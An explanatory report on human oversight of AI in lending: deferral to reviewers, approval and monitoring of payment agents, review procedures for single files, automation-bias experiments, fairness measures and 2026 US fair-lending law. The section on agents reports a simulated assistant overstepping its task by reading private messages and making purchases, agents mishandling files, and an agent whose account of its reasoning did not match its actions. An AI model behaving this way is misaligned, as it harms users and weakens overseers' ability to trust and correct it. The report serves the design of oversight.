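Each square bracket equals 1 if the decision in it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The formula therefore counts the model's errors on the files it keeps and the reviewer's errors on the files that go to a person. The best policy is to send a file to the reviewer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ P(h(x) = y | x),

which means that the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right about that file.

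Learning to defer differs from sending people whatever the model is unsure about. Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right about an applicant with almost no financial records, and a reviewer has a 55 per cent chance. For a self-employed applicant, the model has a 90 per cent chance, and a reviewer who telephones his accountant has a 97 per cent chance. A low-confidence rule would send the reviewer the applicant with few records, even though the model is more likely to be right about her, while learning to defer would send the self-employed applicant.

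The standard version treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that reviewers always have time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, give errors different costs and limit how many cases each analyst receives. If all reviewers were equally good, this would mean multiplying the cost of an error in each file by the reviewer's advantage over the model, then reviewing the files with the highest results until time ran out. The reviewer's advantage on the self-employed applicant's file is 7 percentage points. A loan ten times as costly to get wrong would be reviewed before that file even if the reviewer's advantage were only 1 point.

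In tests on fraud alerts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, so results with real analysts could differ. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the model and the selector together. That approach lets the model perform badly on cases meant for people, and the model would have to decide those cases if the people were unavailable.

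Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their own system, which accounts for how often a reviewer has recently been right, outperformed the standard version in tests with simulated reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty for sending a case to a person with the state of the system, because experts have limited capacity. A doubtful file may be worth a reviewer's time on a quiet morning but not when 60 others are waiting.

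A lender would struggle to estimate how accurate its reviewers are. It would need to know which of their past decisions were right, but it usually can't find this out for applicants they declined. It would also need reviews of ordinary files, because accuracy on borderline cases is a poor guide to accuracy on other files. The random sample can supply some of these reviews.

### Agents that act faster than people can approve

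An AI agent that acts by itself may take dozens of actions on one application and finish before a reviewer opens the file. If people have to approve every action, many soon stop reading the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents, which edit files and run commands. About a third of those who answered questions on permission requests said they had become less careful about them. The study also cites a finding that users of one such agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of its requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless.

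An experiment with clearly excessive requests gives stronger evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of these excessive actions.

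Poorly worded requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the failure in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A request to the lender's staff should state the amount, the recipient and anything unusual, such as an account the applicant opened yesterday.

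**Permission limits** restrict an agent even when nobody is watching it closely. The lender could let its payment agent pay only approved applicants, only into verified accounts and only up to the agreed loan amount. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a bank may document which data and systems an agent can access, what actions it could take and when a person may need to review or suspend it.

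Someone has to set firm limits, though. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. The stakes were small and imaginary, and bank staff following a written policy might do better.

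The software must also enforce the limits. When Yan used a language model to classify tools by what they could do, a simulated "never" rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. The lender would be safer setting a fixed limit in its payment system than relying on a language model to interpret each request.

**Prior approval** is most useful for irreversible actions, which are rare in many settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million agent actions and classed 0.8 per cent as irreversible, though the company's own model did the classifying and almost half the actions were in software engineering. The share would be far higher for a payment agent. The lender pays out 6,000 loans a month, or 300 a working day. At five minutes each, approving them all would take 25 of its reviewers' 30 hours a day, so it might require approval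 only when a loan is large or the bank details have recently changed. It would also need a daily limit on total payments, since a faulty agent could make hundreds of small ones without needing approval.

**Pauses** give people time to step in. Suppose the person monitoring the payment agent needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. Without a speed limit, the agent could pay out all 300 of the day's loans in that time. If the software released one payment every two minutes, only five would go out before she stopped it, but the day's payments would take ten hours.

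Agents can also pause when their instructions are unclear. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The company cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, so these pauses cannot replace the ones the lender sets.

**Monitoring** suits actions that the lender can reverse, as long as the person watching can intervene in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small parts that they could test.

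The developers rarely watched the agent continuously. Some noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The agent's account of its reasoning did not always match what it had done. When developers reviewed the finished work, they often took shortcuts by relying on the plan or on test results, skimming the output, or trusting the agent on subjects they did not know well. Most of their tasks were small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company, so live monitoring may matter more elsewhere.

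Experienced users seem to intervene more. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. The figures do not show whether users interrupted when it mattered most, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

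At the lender, the monitor should watch what the agent does instead of relying on its explanations. She could set alarms for the number of payments per hour, their total value and the share going to new accounts. She would also need authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager. These alarms would still miss some faults. If the agent misdirected one payment in a thousand, only six a month would go wrong, so she should also check a random sample of completed payments.

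## Reviewing an individual recommendation

In experiments, reviewers have both accepted wrong recommendations and reversed right ones. The type of error seems to depend largely on whether the reviewer can get information that the model does not have.

### Reviewers who see only what the model sees

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory AI system from producing discriminatory decisions. The overseers were 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the setup.

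In the first stage of the experiment, 528 members of the public acted as job and loan applicants. As a simulated job, each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As a simulated loan, each received 100 points, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and then chose how much to repay. Repayment was voluntary, and on average they returned 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and the score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

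Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Bankers chose whom to lend to, human resources staff chose whom to hire, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair AI and a third with a generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

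Even when the two overall grades were as far apart as possible, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. In the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues calculated what this cost them.

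| | Points repaid to lenders | If lenders had followed the AI | Sums completed by people hired | If hirers had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did about as well as picking applicants at random, and access to advice did not improve their results. Lenders lost 10 points per loan when they departed from the generic AI's advice and nearly 8 when they departed from the fair AI's.

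The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men, and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI. The generic AI shifted choices towards men. The conference paper on the experiment describes this shift as discrimination against women, but in the full report's detailed analysis, the preference for women shrank overall and became a preference for men among male participants.

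The generic AI also reduced Italians' chances. This effect was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone. The fair AI gave nationality no weight, but German participants who used it still favoured Germans.

These professionals therefore ignored most of what was useful in the advice but still adopted some of its discrimination. Even if advice changes only a few choices in a hundred, it can affect the balance between groups when those changes consistently favor the same group.

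The experiment is a limited guide to lending. Repaying points in a game differs from repaying a loan, and participants earned only a few euros. They saw six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more. They had to choose between two people, whereas a loan reviewer usually approves or declines one. The AI's advantage may be overstated because the experiment had no separate group of applicants for testing the models.

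People followed biased advice far more closely in a US hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four had equally good work histories, and two were White while two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to choose more people from one group than the other.

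Participants favoured White candidates and candidates from the other group about equally when they had no advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured White candidates about 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, they favoured that group about as often. When the recommendations were less biased, participants' choices closely matched that lower level of bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in response to some of them.

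The two experiments' results are more compatible than their figures make them appear. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified, so the résumés gave participants no reason to reject the advice, and participants were paid the same whatever they chose. The European applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had firm views about which of these mattered. People seem to use advice to decide when they have no view of their own, and to discount it when they do, whether or not their view is sound.

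Either habit would be tolerable if people intervened when the advice was worst, but in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Results like this support Green's objection that policies ask overseers to do something they cannot do.

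### Reviewers who can find out more

Studies of people doing their real jobs have had more favourable results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from an algorithm that scores each family. Cheng and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the screeners reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better. But in a related study, De-Arteaga and others found that child welfare screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

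Loan officers can also add information, but they can lose money by doing so. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied about 18,500 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

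The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans the officers approved. On average, the officers lent more than it advised, for longer and at lower rates. Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's on 52 per cent of loans but reduced profit on average by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, because a minority of very bad decisions outweighed many slightly good ones.

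The officers did better when their notes contained soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as how promptly a builder's customers pay, whether relatives would help with repayments, and why someone had sued the borrower. They did worse with complicated applications, in busy periods, when they had personal ties to the borrower, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target.

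These are correlations. The study includes only approved loans, so it cannot show whether the officers refused good borrowers. Chen and colleagues also could not observe what would have happened on the AI's terms, so they estimated it from what borrowers did on the officers' terms.

*Second Opinions*, by Woo, Kim and Ryu, better isolates the reviewers' contribution. LendingClub, an American lending platform, chose some borrowers at random for verification, which let people review the rates its algorithm had set. The paper compares verified borrowers with others who had identical credit profiles. The reviewers set higher rates, and the size of the increase helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted.

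A higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, so the reviewers could have caused the defaults they seemed to predict. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to the platform's funding to separate the two explanations, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified risk that the algorithm missed. They attribute this to people reading the same information differently. Part of the rate increase may have been caution. Chance decided who was verified, so verified borrowers should have been no riskier on average than the matched borrowers, yet they paid more.

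Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences in a score affect experts' judgements. They built two models of similar accuracy that rated applicants to a selective American university on a scale of 1 to 10. The models' ratings differed for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applications. For each application, admissions officers saw the rating from one model, chosen at random.

Showing admissions officers the higher of two conflicting ratings raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The officers also had essays and letters of recommendation, and the university used the ratings mainly to help them decide where to focus. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error includes an increase of about 1 percentage point. The university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so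 an increase of that size would mean about a quarter more admissions. Officers who ignore arbitrary differences between ratings might also fail to notice a rating that is badly wrong.

### What separates the good results from the bad

Extra information explains much of the difference. The call screeners, loan officers and admissions officers all had evidence that the model lacked, while the participants in the two hiring and lending experiments had no such evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. It likewise found that part of the improvement probably came from participants who already knew some answers that the model did not. LendingClub is a partial exception, if its reviewers really had only the same facts as the model.

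Incentives also matter, but paying people to be right does not reliably help. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The incentives an employer sets over months may matter more. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its officers by how many of their loans defaulted as well as by how many they approved. Afterwards, soft information added more value and personal ties did less damage. However, complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

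People also need feedback to learn when their own judgement is better than the model's. Participants in the European experiment received none while making their choices, and those interviewed later said they could not judge their own performance or the AI's without it. Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour, as those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. However, a lender can show reviewers the outcomes of their decisions only for loans it made.

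A reviewer's own prejudices can undo the benefit of a fair model. In the European experiment, people who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, about as much with AI as without it. Lee and colleagues cite a more serious case from Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Like the call screeners, the judges had more information than the algorithm, but their discretion widened the racial gap.

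### A procedure for one file

A good procedure should therefore make reviewers look for new facts, and make it harder for them to act on a hunch or simply agree with the recommendation. The following steps fit within the 20 minutes that the lender in the example allows for each review.

1. **Read the file.** The reviewer reads the application and its documents while the software hides the model's score and recommendation.
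2. **Record a provisional view.** She enters "approve" or "decline", how sure she is, and what would change her mind.
3. **See the output.** The software reveals the recommendation, the score and the facts that affected it most.
4. **Compare reasons.** She checks the model's inputs against the documents and looks for anything that she or the model missed.
5. **Seek missing facts.** If the decision depends on something that is not in the file, she telephones the applicant or asks for a document.
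6. **Decide.** She departs from the recommendation if an input was wrong or if she has found a relevant fact that the model lacked. If she merely weighs the same facts differently, she passes the file to a second reader.
7. **Write the reason.** She names the fact that settled the matter, whether or not she agreed with the model.

The rule in step 6 is stricter than the evidence requires, since LendingClub's reviewers may have improved on the algorithm without any new facts. But the professionals in the European experiment did no better than chance when they relied on their own reading of the same facts, and a lender can't know in advance which group its reviewers resemble. Requiring a fact that someone else can check also makes it harder for a reviewer to act on prejudice, though she could still search harder for reasons to help applicants she likes.

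### Testing the design choices

In **judgement before advice**, the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's answer. This aims to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the model's answer among the remedies that researchers have proposed. But a reviewer who has committed to a view may become reluctant to abandon it.

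Recording a provisional view also shows the lender how much the model's output influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the model on 20 of 100 files, but on only two in their final decisions. The final decisions alone would show only that reviewers agreed with the model on 98 files. With the provisional views, the lender also knows that reviewers changed their minds on 18 of those files, and can check whether they learned something from the output or just deferred to it.

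The software cannot always hide the model's recommendation from the reviewer. She knows what the model recommended if the applicant is appealing against a refusal or if her queue contains only declined applications. Mixing approved and declined applications in the queue makes the recommendation harder to guess.

**Explanations** help less than one might expect. Participants in the European experiment could see how the AI had graded every characteristic, but still made poor use of its advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments. In one, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. In the other, most kinds of explanation had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate.

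Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants answer difficult questions with help from an older language model, a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A loan reviewer using this method would see the best case for approving an applicant next to the reasons for declining her, which might be worthwhile on files where the lender already suspects an error.

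In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer should therefore look for facts that could prove the recommendation wrong. For example, if the model recommends declining someone for unstable income, a letter from the employer might explain the low month, but a second document showing the same low month adds nothing.

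The evidence that **warnings** work is weak. The European participants who were warned that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. Those participants appeared to choose up to 13 per cent more candidates who did not fit stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

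Daish and colleagues tested a more specific warning, a chart showing how biased the AI was and which facts contributed to the bias. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from real criminal records. They worked without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart, in an order that varied between participants. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right no more often than wrong.

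The researchers measured bias as the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. They concluded that the chart made decisions fairer. But overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and they found the system harder to use with the chart.

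The gap may have fallen mostly because of how the researchers measured it. Participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and gaps due to luck shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone with no bias who was right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues say they found no significant problem with the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran before the study, but the observed gaps are close to what chance would produce. A lender should not rely on such charts until an experiment with equal numbers of decisions confirms the effect. A reviewer also could not use a chart to determine whether the model had misjudged a particular applicant, and patterns across many files need a different kind of test.

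The evidence for **coarser advice** is stronger, but it applies to a particular situation. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to judge real applications and paid them a small bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw a probability score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

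The 50 per cent threshold worked best. People who saw only whether an applicant scored above or below it were 4 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than people with no AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the full score.

Giving people less information can help because they often misuse a precise number. Suppose the evidence favours approving anyone who scores above 50, but a cautious reviewer hesitates at 55 and approves readily at 80. If she learns only that the score is above 50, she can't tell a 55 from an 80, so she is more likely to approve someone who scored 55. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed mathematically that the best single threshold is approximately the score at which a rational person who had only the AI's score would switch from declining to approving.

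In the experiment, the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so any design that brought them closer to its decisions was likely to make them more accurate. A reviewer who can telephone an employer, by contrast, can obtain information the AI did not have. At the illustrative lender, the equivalent of a single threshold would be to show "decline" without the score. The reviewer would then not know whether the applicant had scored 10.2 or 40 per cent, or how far a new fact would have to move the score to change the recommendation. Broad bands, such as "just above the cut-off" and "far above it", might preserve most of this information.

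**Withholding the output** for the whole review produces an independent opinion, but it reduces accuracy when the model outperforms the reviewer. The specialists with no AI were 2 points less accurate than those with the full score. A lender that wants to compare a reviewer's opinion with the model's might withhold the output from that reviewer and let someone else combine the two.

A second reader can prevent many wrong reversals. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups showed less social bias and made more accurate decisions than individuals, but they also cite research suggesting that close-knit groups may put agreement ahead of accuracy. The second reader should therefore form a view before learning the first reader's.

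The benefit depends on how the lender combines the two opinions. Suppose, as before, that each reader catches 60 per cent of wrong decisions and reverses 4 per cent of correct ones. If the readers err independently, both will catch a given wrong decision 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both will reverse a given correct one 0.16 per cent of the time (0.04 × 0.04). The table applies these rates to the lender's 1,500 borderline files, 225 of which are wrong, and to its random sample of 300 others, about 10 of which are wrong.

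| Rule for reversing the model | Borderline files: errors fixed | Borderline files: errors created | Random sample: errors fixed | Random sample: errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 135 | 51 | 6 | 12 |
| Both readers must agree | 81 | 2 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| Either reader can reverse | 189 | 100 | 8 | 23 |

For the borderline files, the three rules produce similar net gains of 79 to 89 decisions. For the random sample, only the rule that both readers must agree does more good than harm. This rule also adds little work, because the second reader sees only the files that the first wants to reverse. In the random sample that is about 18 files, or six hours' work a month. The true benefit would be smaller, because real readers will often make the same mistakes, especially if they have seen the same output.

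**Written reasons** can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the model if only disagreement requires them. Beck and colleagues had some participants supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures. A lender creates the same incentive if it requires a paragraph for every reversal but a single click for every agreement. Asking for a sentence either way takes a little time on each file, but makes agreement no easier than disagreement. The second-reader rule has a similar drawback, since a reversal leads to more scrutiny. The lender can reduce this by also sending the second reader some files on which the first reader agreed with the model.

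Reviewers' attitudes towards AI also matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, they predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. Sceptics noticed more errors and were more accurate, while enthusiasts relied on the AI too much. Scepticism is a drawback where the model is usually right, as it was in the European experiment, so a lender might pair reviewers who have different attitudes.

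### One application, step by step

Suppose the lender's random sample includes the applicant with the 14 per cent score, and the software holds her letter until the review is over.

The reviewer spends six minutes reading the file with the score hidden. The applicant normally earns €2,400 a month, pays €800 in rent and repays €250 on existing debts. She has been in her job for eight months. In March she earned only €900, and the file does not explain why. The reviewer takes a minute to enter "approve, fairly sure" and adds that she would change her mind if the drop in income looked permanent.

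The software then shows her the model's recommendation to decline, the 14 per cent score and the two facts that raised it most: a low average income over the past three months and only eight months in the job. She spends three minutes comparing these reasons with her own. The inputs match the documents, and she had already taken the short time in the job into account. The remaining difference is the drop in income in March. She had assumed it was temporary, but she had no more evidence for that than the model had for the opposite.

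She phones the applicant, who says she took unpaid leave to care for her father. The applicant emails her April payslip, which shows €2,400, and a letter from her employer confirming the dates of the leave. Calling her and checking the documents takes eight minutes.

The new fact matters because the model's 14 per cent is an average over people with similar records. Suppose half of those people had a temporary drop in income and 8 per cent of them defaulted, while the other half had a lasting drop and 20 per cent of them defaulted. The average is

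0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 14%.

The model cannot distinguish the two kinds of applicant because its data do not record why someone's income fell. The reviewer now can, and an 8 per cent risk is below the lender's 10 per cent cut-off. If the employer had said it had permanently cut the applicant's hours, the risk would have been 20 per cent, and the reviewer should have abandoned her provisional view. If nobody had answered the telephone, she would have had no more information than the model, and should have waited for the payslip instead of approving the loan on a guess.

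She uses her last two minutes to propose approval and write the reason: "Unpaid leave in March, confirmed by employer. April payslip shows full pay. Model had only the lower average." A second reader, who sees the documents but not her conclusion, also favours approval, and the lender makes the loan.

In practice the lender would not know the 8 and 20 per cent figures, because it has never recorded why applicants' incomes fell. The reviewer had to judge that a confirmed return to full pay lowered the risk enough. If reviewers record the cause each time they find one, the lender can eventually compare these borrowers' repayments with the model's predictions and decide whether to start asking every applicant about a drop in income.

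## Testing for bias across all decisions

The reviewer in the last example corrected one decision, but a bias against group B would show only in the lender's totals. In one month, the illustrative lender's model approves 4,480 of 7,000 applicants from group A, or 64 per cent, and 1,520 of 3,000 from group B, or 50.7 per cent. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 50.7 / 64 = 0.79. At group A's rate, the model would have approved another 400 applicants from group B.

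The lender first has to rule out luck. Even if the model treated both groups alike and approved 60 per cent of each on average, the two rates would differ slightly from month to month. The typical size of such a chance difference, called its standard error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/7,000 + 1/3,000)) = 1.07 percentage points.

The actual difference of 13.3 points is 12.5 times the standard error, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. If a reviewer reads only 200 files in the same proportions, 140 from group A and 60 from group B, the standard error rises to 7.6 points and the same difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8 times in 100. The reviewer would notice the gap only if she kept a tally by group.

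Many institutions compare the ratio with 0.80. This "four-fifths rule" comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and the guidelines said smaller differences could also count as adverse impact.

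A ratio above 0.80 therefore does not rule out bias. The lender could reach 0.80 by approving 16 more people from group B, which would leave 384 of the 400 missing approvals unexplained. Even at a ratio of 0.95, the gap between its approval rates would be 3 standard errors. A small branch with 20 applicants from each group might approve 13 from group A and 10 from group B. Its ratio would be 0.77, but the gap would be only 1 standard error.

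### Measures that conflict

The adverse impact ratio depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. The standardised difference in scores does not:

(mean score of group B − mean score of group A) / standard deviation of all scores.

If the average predicted risk is 9.9 per cent in group B and 7.9 per cent in group A, and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the groups differ by 0.33 standard deviations. This measure also suits insurance pricing, where the output is a price rather than a yes or no.

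Equal error rates are a different standard. The lender compares two probabilities across the groups:

P(declined | would repay) and P(approved | would default).

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. For every score *s* and both groups,

P(default | score = s, group) = s.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a model scores 100 applicants from each group at either 5 or 20 per cent, and the lender approves everyone with the lower score.

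| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5%, approved | 60, of whom 3 would default | 40, of whom 2 would default |
| Score of 20%, declined | 40, of whom 8 would default | 60, of whom 12 would default |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| Good borrowers declined | 32 of 89 (36%) | 48 of 86 (56%) |
| Defaulters approved | 3 of 11 (27%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.67, and group B members who would repay are much more likely to be turned away than group A members who would repay.

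Suppose the lender equalises approval rates by also approving 20 members of group B who scored 20 per cent. The share of good borrowers it declines in group B falls to 37 per cent, close to group A's. But it now approves 6 of group B's 14 defaulters, or 43 per cent, so four more people take on debts they will not repay. It also treats applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which discrimination law usually forbids.

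No cleverer adjustment would remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that would default and *v* is the share of its declined applicants who would default, then

P(declined | would repay) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − P(approved | would default)).

For group B this is 0.14/0.86 × 0.8/0.2 × 12/14 = 0.56, as in the table. Here *v* is 20 per cent in both groups but *p* is 11 per cent in one and 14 per cent in the other, so the two error rates cannot both match between the groups. Both could match only if the groups defaulted equally often or the model made no such mistakes. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, cites proofs of this kind by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and others.

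Somebody therefore has to choose a measure and justify it. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which people pick whichever measure makes their model look fair. The lender can guard against this by writing down its measure and the reason for it before anyone calculates a result.

Approval rates are a reasonable starting point, since the lender knows them for every applicant. They are also the usual measure in American credit discrimination cases, according to Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Error rates more closely reflect the harm to creditworthy applicants who are declined, but the lender usually cannot tell which declined applicants would have repaid. Calibration is a useful check on whether the score understates or overstates one group's risk, but it does not show whether the model lacks the information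 needed to tell good borrowers from bad ones in group B.

### When a gap is unlawful

Meding explains that European law forbids two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. The victim does not have to prove intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. An organisation can justify such a rule if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. A lender that declines people with heavy debts might succeed with that defence, even if more of them belong to group B.

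Disparate impact is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Under the traditional test, a practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory practice could not reasonably meet equally well. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included this "effects test" since 1977.

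In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its official Regulation B page, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including the use of a neutral-looking variable as a deliberate stand-in for a protected characteristic.

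The CFPB argues that the statute's wording does not support claims based on effects alone. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies that Congress modelled the statute on a 1971 Supreme Court employment case that accepted such claims, and that regulators under both parties agreed for decades. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, with NCLC among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

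At the end of 2026, an American lender's exposure therefore depends on the type of loan and the state. For mortgages, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department formalised its own reading in a 2013 rule, as it explained in a January proposal in the Federal Register (2026). The proposal would delete that rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026), but would not overturn the Court's decision.

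State law matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

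In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks how they use AI in lending and what human oversight they have, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

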